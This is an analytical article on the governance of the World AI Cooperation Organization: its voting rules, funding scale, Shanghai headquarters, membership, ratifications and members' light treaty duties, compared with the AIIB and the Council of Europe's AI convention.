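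WAICO has no executive committee, which in many treaty organizations is a small group of members that supervises the staff between annual meetings. The Council could create one, since Articles 5 and 6 let it establish subsidiary bodies, but until it does, the Secretariat may work for most of the year with little supervision. For example, if the Secretariat chose a Chinese cloud company in October to host the platform that matches supply with demand, a member that objected might have to wait until the next plenary to raise the matter, unless the rules of procedure allowed special sessions. By then, the platform could be running.

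### Voting with 38 members

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only if at least two-thirds of all member states attend (the quorum). It then tries to decide by consensus, which normally means that no member formally objects. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Each member's vote counts equally, regardless of its money or population, so China's vote has the same weight as Dominica's.

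Only states that have ratified the agreement count as members for this purpose. If all 38 founding members ratified, the quorum would be 26, and the rule would work as follows.

| Situation | Votes needed to adopt | Votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 members vote | 26 | 13 |
| Only 26 members attend, and all vote | 18 | 9 |
| 26 members attend, and 8 of them abstain | 12 | 7 |

The last row assumes that abstaining members are not "voting", which is the usual reading of the phrase. A simple majority of 38 members would be 20, so the two-thirds rule is stricter when everyone votes. At a poorly attended session, however, fewer than 20 members could adopt a decision for the whole organization.

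If every member voted, China would need 25 other members to pass a proposal and 12 to block one. SESEC's list of members includes 13 African countries, exactly enough to block a proposal if they voted together. They could also prevent a session from taking decisions by all staying away, because the remaining 25 members would be one short of the quorum. But African governments disagree on many issues and may never act as a group in WAICO.

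The Council may also struggle each year to assemble the 26 delegations it needs for a quorum, because sending officials to Shanghai is expensive for a small ministry in Togo or Lesotho. It could allow members to attend online, or pay for travel from the budget. If China paid for the travel itself, it would help poorer countries take part and also make it easier to hold the meetings China wanted.

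While the Council is seeking consensus, a single objection is enough to hold up a proposal. What happens next depends on who decides that the Council has exhausted "every effort", which no published account specifies. If Brazil objected to a standard for medical chatbots, for example, the Chairperson could call a vote the same afternoon, or set up a working group and return to the text a year later. Either way, the Chairperson could claim to have followed Article 7, although the second course would be much closer to the principle of consultation.

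Magliveras is more concerned about WAICO's first months. The agreement enters into force with three ratifications, so the Council could start with three members and a quorum of two. He writes that one vote in favour would then be enough for a decision. That is true only if the other member present abstains, because two-thirds of two is more than one. His minimum of 13 votes for a Council of 29 also looks slightly low, because a decision would take 14 if the 20 members needed for a quorum all voted.

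His underlying concern is still sound. China has already ratified, so it and one other government could adopt the rules of procedure, approve the first budget and perhaps choose the head of the Secretariat before most signatories had ratified. Members that joined later could change the rules by a two-thirds vote, but they would find it harder to replace the head of the Secretariat mid-term. China could avoid the problem by waiting for more ratifications before calling the first session, or by asking the Council to make only temporary appointments.

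### Observers, companies and civil groups

The Council may grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization, according to SESEC. The United States could therefore follow WAICO's work without joining if it asked and the Council agreed. SESEC mentions no similar status for companies, universities or civil groups.

What observers gain depends on the rules. One model is the *Rules of Procedure* (2024) of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization in Stockholm that supports democracy. Its observers receive meeting documents and minutes, and its Council informs them of its decisions. In return, they must be willing to make substantive contributions to its work, which can include money. International IDEA's Council meets in private unless it decides otherwise. WAICO could adopt similar rules, but if it also met in private and published no minutes, people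 outside government would learn about a new technical standard only after its Council had adopted it.

Engineers and researchers are most likely to take part through working groups. The Council can create these as needed, and nothing in the published accounts limits them to government officials. But invited experts can lose their invitations. For example, a researcher who criticized a Chinese company's model at one meeting would have no right to attend the next, unless the Council had adopted rules on how working groups choose their members.

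A company could not become an observer, but it could help pay for WAICO's work. Article 9 lets WAICO accept contributions from corporations and individuals, as well as from governments and international organizations. The Council must approve each contribution, and contributions must not restrict or distort WAICO's purposes or functions.

The second condition would stop a crude bargain, such as money in return for a favourable standard, but most conflicts of interest are less obvious. Suppose a Chinese AI developer offers free computing power to a working group that tests medical chatbots, including its own. The gift helps WAICO do its job, so a member would have trouble showing that it distorts anything. But the group might be reluctant to publish a bad result about the company it depended on. The Council could use its financial regulations to require the Secretariat to publish every gift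 and to refuse support from companies whose products it is testing.

### Who pays

WAICO's regular income comes from members' annual contributions. The Council is to set these on a scale based on each country's contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency that coordinates international mail. It may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras counts ten UPU classes, which run from one unit to 50, plus a half-unit class for the least developed countries, so the largest contributor pays 100 times as much as the smallest.

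If WAICO copied those units, China might pay 50 units, five of the larger members ten each, 22 countries one each, and ten of the poorest half a unit each, for a total of 127. With a budget of $10 million a year, China would pay about $3.9 million and Lesotho about $39,000. The 26 members that paid least would together provide about a sixth of the money, and they could adopt the budget over China's objection.

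Magliveras finds it unclear why WAICO's founders chose this model. They may have wanted to keep China's share down. On the UN's budget scale, China pays about 20 percent and the other WAICO members together pay around 6 percent. If WAICO split its costs in the same proportions, China would pay roughly three-quarters, and the organization would look much more like a Chinese agency. The UPU classes spread the cost more evenly because the top class has a ceiling, however large a country's economy.

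The UPU's classes are in Article 150 of its General Regulations, and UPU members can change them, as they did in the *Third Additional Protocol to the General Regulations*. If Kenya moved to a different class for postal reasons, the link to the UPU might change its WAICO contribution as well. The Council could prevent this by fixing the WAICO scale for several years at a time.

A modest ceiling on China's regular share does not limit what it can give voluntarily. The word "governments" in Article 9 probably covers members as well as governments outside WAICO. If so, the Council would have to approve China's gifts, and 13 members voting together could refuse one, although poor countries seldom turn down free training. Magliveras presumes that the word refers only to governments outside WAICO. On that reading, the article has no obvious category for an extra gift from China, which would be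 odd because China prepared the treaty and probably expects to subsidize WAICO's costs.

Neither the size of the first budget nor China's share of it is public. The articles that Magliveras describes identify the possible sources of money but give no amounts. The balance between those sources could affect how much influence China has. For example, if assessed contributions paid for the staff and Chinese gifts paid for most of the projects, members would control the payroll, but China would have the most influence over which courses and platforms went ahead.

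### Shanghai as headquarters

The published accounts place the headquarters in Shanghai but do not cover immunities or a host-country agreement, the separate treaty in which an organization and its host settle how local law will apply to it. WAICO will almost certainly need such an agreement. The New Development Bank, also headquartered in Shanghai, concluded one with China in 2016.

Such an agreement usually stops local police from entering the premises without permission, protects the organization's archives and exempts it from most taxes. Its staff can't be sued or prosecuted for their official work. The host also promises to admit delegates, including those from governments it is in dispute with.

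These protections would have unusual uses at an organization for AI. If a WAICO working group found that a popular Chinese model gave dangerous medical advice, inviolable archives would prevent Chinese authorities from seizing the test results. The protection would need to extend to data on a commercial company's servers, because Chinese law could otherwise oblige the company to hand it over. Staff would also need unrestricted internet access. China blocks many foreign websites, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there, so a team in Shanghai could have trouble comparing Chinese models with American ones.

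A good agreement does not guarantee that the host country will comply with it. A 1947 agreement requires the United States to admit people with business at the UN in New York, but in 1988 the US refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. The General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. WAICO's Council could respond to a similar refusal by meeting in another member's capital, if its rules allowed that.

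### Influence without extra votes

The voting rule limits what China can push through the Council, but as the host, it has other sources of influence. Two existing treaty bodies headquartered in China help show how much formal rules restrain it.

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), which opened in Beijing in 2016, gives China far more formal power than WAICO does. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures*, following the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, lists two of the choices that founders face: whether states have equal or weighted votes, and how large a majority a decision needs. The AIIB weights votes mainly by each member's share of the capital, which gives China about 26 percent of the votes. The bank's most important decisions, such as electing the president or amending the founding treaty, require three-quarters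 of the voting power, so China can block them alone. Both of the bank's presidents so far have been Chinese.

The bank has nevertheless acted in ways one might not expect of an instrument of China. In June 2020, two days after a deadly clash between Chinese and Indian soldiers on their disputed border, it approved a $750 million loan to India, which has been its largest borrower. In March 2022 it put its business with Russia and Belarus on hold, although both had friendly relations with China.

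Equal votes may restrain China less in WAICO than unequal votes have in the AIIB. The bank raises money from international investors and needs a strong credit rating, and its members include Germany, France, Britain and India, which could leave or object without great loss. WAICO sells no bonds, and most of its members depend on China for technology or finance.

Some complaints about the AIIB concern matters outside its voting rules. Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran its communications, resigned in June 2023 and alleged that members of the Communist Party dominated the bank from within. The bank called this baseless, and its own review found no evidence for it, but Canada froze its participation. The allegation is hard to judge from outside. The case shows that a government may lose trust in an organization because of how it believes the staff operate, even if it does not object to how votes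 are distributed.

The other, closer comparison is the International Organization for Mediation, which helps settle disputes and is based in Hong Kong. China led its creation, 33 countries signed its convention in May 2025, and the convention came into force that August after the required three ratifications. The organization is formally less unequal because it has no share capital on which to weight votes, but its first secretary-general still came from the host's side. She is Teresa Cheng, a former justice secretary of Hong Kong. Her influence is limited because mediation needs the consent of both parties, and a government that distrusts the organization can take its dispute elsewhere. WAICO's members can likewise decline a course or a model, but they would find it harder to avoid a common standard once their neighbours had adopted it.

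In both comparisons the host country supplied the first leader, though neither settles what will happen in WAICO. A first head of the Secretariat from Kenya or Brazil would be better evidence of independence than anything in Article 7. A Chinese head would give members more reason to want deputies from other countries and published recruitment rules, but would not prove that China controlled the organization.

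A host can also shape an organization by preparing its first documents. One example is the International Mangrove Center, a smaller treaty body in Shenzhen, China, that works on coastal forests. An interim secretariat drafted the Center's rules of procedure and sent them to members and signatories for three rounds of comment, according to *通过议事规则* (2026), a paper for the first Council meeting, held on 26 July 2026. Seven countries made 25 comments in the first two rounds, on subjects including the quorum, representation and deadlines for documents.

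The interim secretariat accepted most of the comments, so this was real consultation. But it turned down requests to add French and Spanish as working languages because the budget could not support them. If WAICO made the same choice, officials from Senegal, Togo, Cuba and Nicaragua would have to negotiate technical standards in a foreign language. The consultation also shows how much the first draft matters, since only seven countries found the time or the reason to comment on the center's 52 articles in those rounds.

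WAICO is at a similar stage, but no published account identifies who is drafting the Council's rules. Chinese officials are the most likely drafters. The other members' best chance to influence the text is before the first session, when they can comment on a draft without needing 26 votes to change it.

International IDEA deals with its host more openly, by giving it a seat on its steering committee. Magliveras describes no reserved seat for China in WAICO. A formal seat lets the other members see what the host asks for and respond in the same meeting, though having no such seat looks fairer on paper. In WAICO, Chinese officials could settle practical matters directly with a Secretariat in their own country, and the rest of the Council might never hear about it.

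More broadly, Basu predicted that China would use WAICO to build an early consensus on AI governance and then coordinate positions at the UN. The treaty gives China a basis for trying, since Article 3 lists building policy consensus among the organization's functions. China also has experience with this kind of work. It and Zambia, now a WAICO signatory, lead a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on AI capacity building.

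The voting rule would limit the usefulness of a common position. A text that all 38 members could accept, from Brazil to Belarus, would probably avoid the most disputed subjects, such as surveillance or online speech. China could win a two-thirds vote on a sharper text, but no rule in the published accounts would oblige the 12 outvoted members to support it at the UN. Basu noted that many developing countries use Chinese AI products and attend Chinese seminars without accepting Beijing's state-centred approach. He also wrote in May that they had not backed the new institutions China was proposing. Since then, 37 other governments have backed one by becoming founding members, but they could still vote differently from China in the General Assembly.

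## Joining, duties and leaving

Any state can apply to join WAICO, but the Council must approve the application, according to Magliveras. China's original offer was slightly broader. In 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, an official at China's Foreign Ministry, said that membership would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The difference would matter to Kosovo, for example, which China, Russia and Serbia do not recognize as a state. If all 38 founding members had ratified and voted, any 13 of them could keep Kosovo out.

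The countries that signed on 16 July did not need approval, because there was no Council yet to give it. Xinhua reported that signing made them founding members. Eight more governments signed two weeks later with less ceremony. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day, according to CCTV's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Vietnam sent the diplomat temporarily in charge of its embassy, as Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) also records. A signature has the same legal effect whatever the signer's rank, as long as the government has authorized that person to sign.

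That brought the count to 37, and by 9 November it was 38. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman who gave the later figure, did not name the latest member in the remarks quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He welcomed further members but gave no closing date, so it is unclear whether a country that signed today would count as a founding member or need the Council's approval.

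Founding members seem to gain little beyond prestige and the ability to join without that approval. Each WAICO member has one vote regardless of when it joined, whereas the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank gave each founding member 600 extra votes.

### Where the members are

Most of the first signatories were from Africa and Asia, as were most of the later ones. The table combines SESEC's regional count with the eight signatures of late July.

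| Region | Signed on 16 July | Added on 30 and 31 July | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 13 | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 16 |
| Africa | 10 | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 13 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | Dominica | 5 |
| Europe | 2 | Georgia | 3 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 37 |

Press counts of the first signatories do not always add up. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus ten African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, one short of the 29 in its headline. Since SESEC lists four Latin American signatories, the missing country is from that region, presumably Nicaragua.

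The 37 members do not include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, India or any European Union country. Any duties in the agreement will therefore not apply to the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. China is the only member whose companies compete with the leading American developers.

WAICO's membership also limits the technology it can pass on. American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to Russia and Iran, so a supplier that depends on American technology could not offer the same equipment to every member through WAICO's matching platform. Chinese suppliers might face fewer restrictions, which would give them another advantage there.

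### Two known approvals, and three needed

Cambodia had signed the agreement but not yet legally joined the organization when its state news agency ran the headline *Cambodia Joins New World AI Alliance* (Agence Kampuchea Presse, 2026). The minister of post and telecommunications signed for Cambodia, but under the country's constitution both houses of parliament vote on a treaty before the king ratifies it. The government then has to deliver a formal document to the depositary, the state or official that keeps the treaty and informs the other parties.

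China completed its domestic vote first. The NPC Standing Committee approved the agreement on 6 November, 113 days after the signing, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Its decision attaches no reservation or declaration.

Russia followed on 18 November. Kazakov (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported for the state broadcaster Vesti that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement and telling the foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government. The instruction suggests China is the depositary. If so, China has to act impartially in that role, for example by telling all signatories about a reservation it dislikes.

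The way Russia approved the WAICO agreement is a clue to what the treaty requires. The headline of Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) uses 批准, the Chinese word for ratification, but the article quotes a decree saying that Russia "accepts" (接受) the agreement. Internationally, acceptance binds a state just as ratification does, if the treaty allows it, but Russia has different procedures for the two. A 1995 federal law requires parliament to ratify any treaty that would require changes to federal laws or make an international organization's decisions legally binding on Russia. Since the government used a decree, its lawyers evidently thought the agreement did neither. They had the full text and a legal reason to check, though another member's lawyers could disagree.

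Two governments are therefore known to have approved the agreement, and Article 15 requires three. The official count could differ slightly, because a domestic vote does not count until the depositary has the document, and a smaller country could have finished the process without much publicity.

The WAICO agreement has not progressed especially quickly by the standards of China's recent treaties. It had only two known approvals after four months, while the convention on the International Organization for Mediation, which also needed three ratifications, came into force about three months after its signing. Economic Daily presented China's approval of the WAICO agreement in under four months as proof of urgency, arguing that cooperation on AI governance "cannot wait".

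Larger democracies may take much longer to join. Brazil signed the founding treaty of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2015 but did not become a full member until 2020. If it took as long with WAICO, it would miss the Council's first few annual sessions. The UN Charter allowed for such delays. A country that had signed it became an original member on the day it deposited its ratification, even if the Charter was already in force. A similar clause in WAICO's agreement would let Brazil keep its founding status, but Brazil would still have missed the votes on the first rules and budgets.

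### What signatories owe in the meantime

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to states that have consented to be bound, presumably now including China and Russia, until the treaty takes effect, provided that this is not unduly delayed.

Few actions would violate this rule in WAICO's case. Indonesia could ignore the organization, pass any AI law it liked or join a rival body without breaking it, because WAICO could still do its work. A secret deal with another government to block every WAICO project would come closer to a violation, since its aim would be to make the treaty useless. The rule doesn't require Indonesia to pay a contribution, attend meetings or ratify.

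Indonesia and South Africa are not parties to the Vienna Convention, but lawyers generally regard the core of Article 18 as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A signatory can easily leave at this stage by announcing that it will not become a party, as Russia did in November 2016 with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000. A WAICO signatory could do the same without using the agreement's withdrawal article.

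### The duties of a member

The wording of each clause matters more after ratification. "Shall" normally marks a firm duty, while "endeavour to" requires only a genuine effort. "Encourage" is weaker still, and in Article 3 it describes WAICO's actions rather than its members'. By these distinctions, the published accounts of the agreement show one firm duty.

| Possible duty | Basis in the published accounts | Strength |
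|---|---|---|
| Pay an annual contribution | Article 9, with amounts set by the Council | Firm |
| Cooperate on policy, standards and open-source software | Article 3, as work for WAICO to support | Weak |
| Send reports to the Secretariat | No clause reported | None known |
| Give WAICO and its staff legal immunities | No clause reported | None known, but likely in some form |
| Carry out the Council's decisions on AI | No clause reported | None known |
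| Restrict how AI is built or used | No clause reported | None known |

**Contributions.** The duty to pay is firm because the Council fixes the sum and anyone can check whether a member has paid it. The consequences of falling behind are less clear. In the UN General Assembly, a country loses its vote once it owes at least two full years of contributions, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. Venezuela, a WAICO signatory, has lost its vote there several times. A similar penalty in WAICO would fall hardest on poor members, though their contributions should be small.

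**Cooperation.** No reported clause requires a member to join a particular project, share a dataset or release a model. If WAICO asked Pakistan for medical records in Urdu to train a diagnostic system, Pakistan could refuse or ask for money. Membership may still carry a general duty to deal with the organization in good faith. The International Court of Justice relied on such a duty in 1980, when members of the World Health Organization wanted to move a regional office out of Egypt. It held that Egypt and the WHO had to consult each other, negotiate over the arrangements and allow a reasonable period of notice. If WAICO's members wanted to move the organization out of Shanghai, China and WAICO would probably have the same duties to each other.

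Many treaties rely on reports because they have no inspectors. Reports let other governments see what a country has done and question it. WAICO could send members a voluntary survey on a topic such as the use of AI in hospitals, but members with embarrassing answers would be the least likely to return it.

**Immunities.** An agreement with China would protect WAICO's staff in Shanghai but not on a visit to Nairobi. The UN dealt with this problem through a separate convention in 1946, which members joined one by one. Immunity from local courts usually requires an exception to national law, so Russia's use of a decree suggests that WAICO's founders may also have left the details to a later text. The agreement could still include a short clause promising "necessary" immunities.

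Some Council decisions bind members because they concern how WAICO runs. If the Council raises Kenya's contribution by a valid vote, Kenya owes the higher amount even if it voted against the increase. That reason doesn't apply to decisions about AI policy. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to "accept and carry out" the Security Council's decisions, but nobody has reported a similar promise in the WAICO agreement. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce binding rules, but Russia's choice of procedure is evidence against his view.

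**Building and using AI.** No article in the published accounts forbids a type of system, requires a safety test or gives people a right to challenge an automated decision. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, files the treaty under "design and testing standards" in its entry *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, but that label fits a subject WAICO may work on, not a rule that developers in member countries have to follow. The restriction to civilian AI applies only to WAICO itself, so no reported clause prevents a member from using AI in its missiles.

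### Disputes, reservations, amendment and withdrawal

The published accounts give an article number for only one of these four subjects, withdrawal. If the agreement does not address the other three, general treaty law covers much of them.

If Brazil and China disagreed about what Article 9 allowed, they would first negotiate, and the Council might offer an interpretation. Either could go to the International Court of Justice only if both had accepted its jurisdiction. China has long rejected treaty clauses that would let another country take it to the court without its specific consent, and it usually says so when it ratifies. The decision of 6 November contains no such statement, so the WAICO agreement probably has no such clause. Disputes would then stay between governments, where a small member would have less leverage than in court.

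A reservation is a statement by which a state excludes or changes part of a treaty for itself. Under the Vienna Convention, a reservation to a treaty that creates an organization needs the acceptance of that organization's competent organ, unless the treaty provides otherwise. Vietnam therefore could not exempt itself from contributions by writing an exemption into its ratification. The Council would have to accept the exemption, and the Council does not exist until the treaty enters into force.

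**Amendment** is the most important of the four for a government that likes the agreement because it requires so little. Under the default rule, an amendment binds only the countries that accept it. Founding treaties often depart from this because an organization can't easily operate under two versions of its rules. An amendment to the UN Charter, for example, binds every member once two-thirds have voted for it and two-thirds, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. If WAICO's agreement had a similar rule, two-thirds of the members could later require all of them to report AI incidents. A ministry should therefore read the amendment clause before it advises its parliament that membership requires little.

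Article 17 lets a member leave. A withdrawing state normally remains responsible for debts from its time as a member, so Togo could not cancel unpaid contributions by resigning. The practical consequences could be greater than the legal ones. Togo might lose its place on WAICO's courses and its access to the matching platform, and it might worry about China's reaction. These consequences would be minor for a member that had received little from WAICO or China.

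It could be harder for the organization to remove a member than for a member to leave. Magliveras describes no article on suspension or expulsion. General treaty law lets the other parties act against a state after a serious breach, but a government that has promised only to pay can hardly commit a serious breach by misusing AI. The Council of Europe was able to expel Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, because its statute requires members to respect human rights and the rule of law and lets it expel those that seriously violate this duty.

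### Compared with the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI mainly sets out governments' obligations, whereas the WAICO agreement mainly creates an organization. The convention also has more selective membership. Its preamble refers to extending cooperation to other states that share the Council of Europe's values. Once the convention is in force, a country outside the Council of Europe that did not help draft it can join only by invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent.

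Georgia has signed both treaties, so it can show how their duties differ. Suppose its welfare agency uses an AI system to decide who receives disability payments, and the system wrongly rejects 200 people. As a party to the convention, Georgia would need measures that let those people learn enough about the decision to contest it. It would also have to assess the system's risks to human rights and take steps to reduce them. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, it would have to report to the other parties on how it was carrying out the convention. The reported articles of the WAICO agreement would require none of this, though WAICO could offer the agency a course on testing such systems if Georgia wanted one.

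| | WAICO agreement, as reported | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty on a party | Pay contributions | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Regular reports | None known | Required |
| Remedies for people harmed | None known | Required |
| Approvals needed to take effect | 3 | 5, including 3 Council of Europe members |
| Disputes between parties | No clause reported | Negotiation or other peaceful means |
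| Reservations | No clause reported | Prohibited, apart from one for federal states |
| Withdrawal | Article 17 | Allowed, with about three months' notice |

The convention's duties are legally binding but give its parties considerable latitude. Its exemptions for national security and defence would cover some of the most intrusive systems. Research on systems not yet in use is also outside its scope, unless testing them could affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

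The largest gap is in how the convention covers private companies. The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them, such as a contractor that runs the welfare agency's software. Each country chooses whether to apply the convention's duties to other private companies or take "other appropriate measures". If a Georgian bank's AI refused loans to the same 200 people, Georgia might respond with a detailed law or something much looser. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned that the draft was so general and declaratory that countries would apply it differently.

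Enforcement is also fairly weak. The parties meet to discuss reports and may make recommendations, but the convention creates no court. The 200 Georgians might still be able to take their case to the European Court of Human Rights, because Georgia is bound by the separate European Convention on Human Rights. People in Japan or Canada, which have also signed the AI convention, don't have that option.

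The convention was also slow to take effect. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. By mid-2025 more than a dozen countries and the EU had signed, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but none had ratified. A signatory that has not ratified the convention has the same limited duty of restraint as one that has not ratified the WAICO agreement. The convention's stronger text therefore gives people in a country no additional protection until the convention is in force and that country has ratified it.

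### The case for and against light duties

Light duties helped WAICO gather 37 signatures in 15 days. A government with no AI law, few specialists and a crowded parliamentary timetable can accept a modest bill much more easily than new legal procedures. Reporting can also be a burden, because the few officials in a small ministry who understand AI might have to write the report, attend the Council and run the training course.

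An agreement that begins with few duties can gain stronger rules later. The 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer set no limits on the chemicals destroying it, but governments added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The 1985 convention did, however, already require countries to cooperate on research and exchange information, and the United States, then a leading producer of the chemicals, took part in both agreements. WAICO's members have no known duty to exchange information, and most of the leading AI developers are outside its membership.

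George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known argument against easy treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that governments often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the governments would have done anyway. If that were true of WAICO, its members could comply perfectly without changing how they use AI, and wide membership would be poor evidence of success.

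The lack of a check on members is most serious when the harm falls on people in other countries. If Laos buys a poor translation system, Laotians bear most of the harm and have some chance of getting their government to fix it. If a member lets criminals on its territory use AI agents to attack hospitals abroad, the victims have no influence over that government, and the published accounts of WAICO describe no provision that the victims' own governments could invoke. Those governments would have to rely on general international law or another treaty.

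Because members' duties are light, Lesotho does not have to adopt a Chinese standard, but China also does not have to supply Lesotho with a model, keep an existing one available or warn it about a dangerous fault. For a country that joins mainly to obtain technology, a firm duty on the supplier could be more useful than being free of reporting duties itself. A short clause could require members to tell one another about serious faults in systems they export. China would do most of this work, and the clause would require almost nothing of Lesotho, which exports hardly any such systems.
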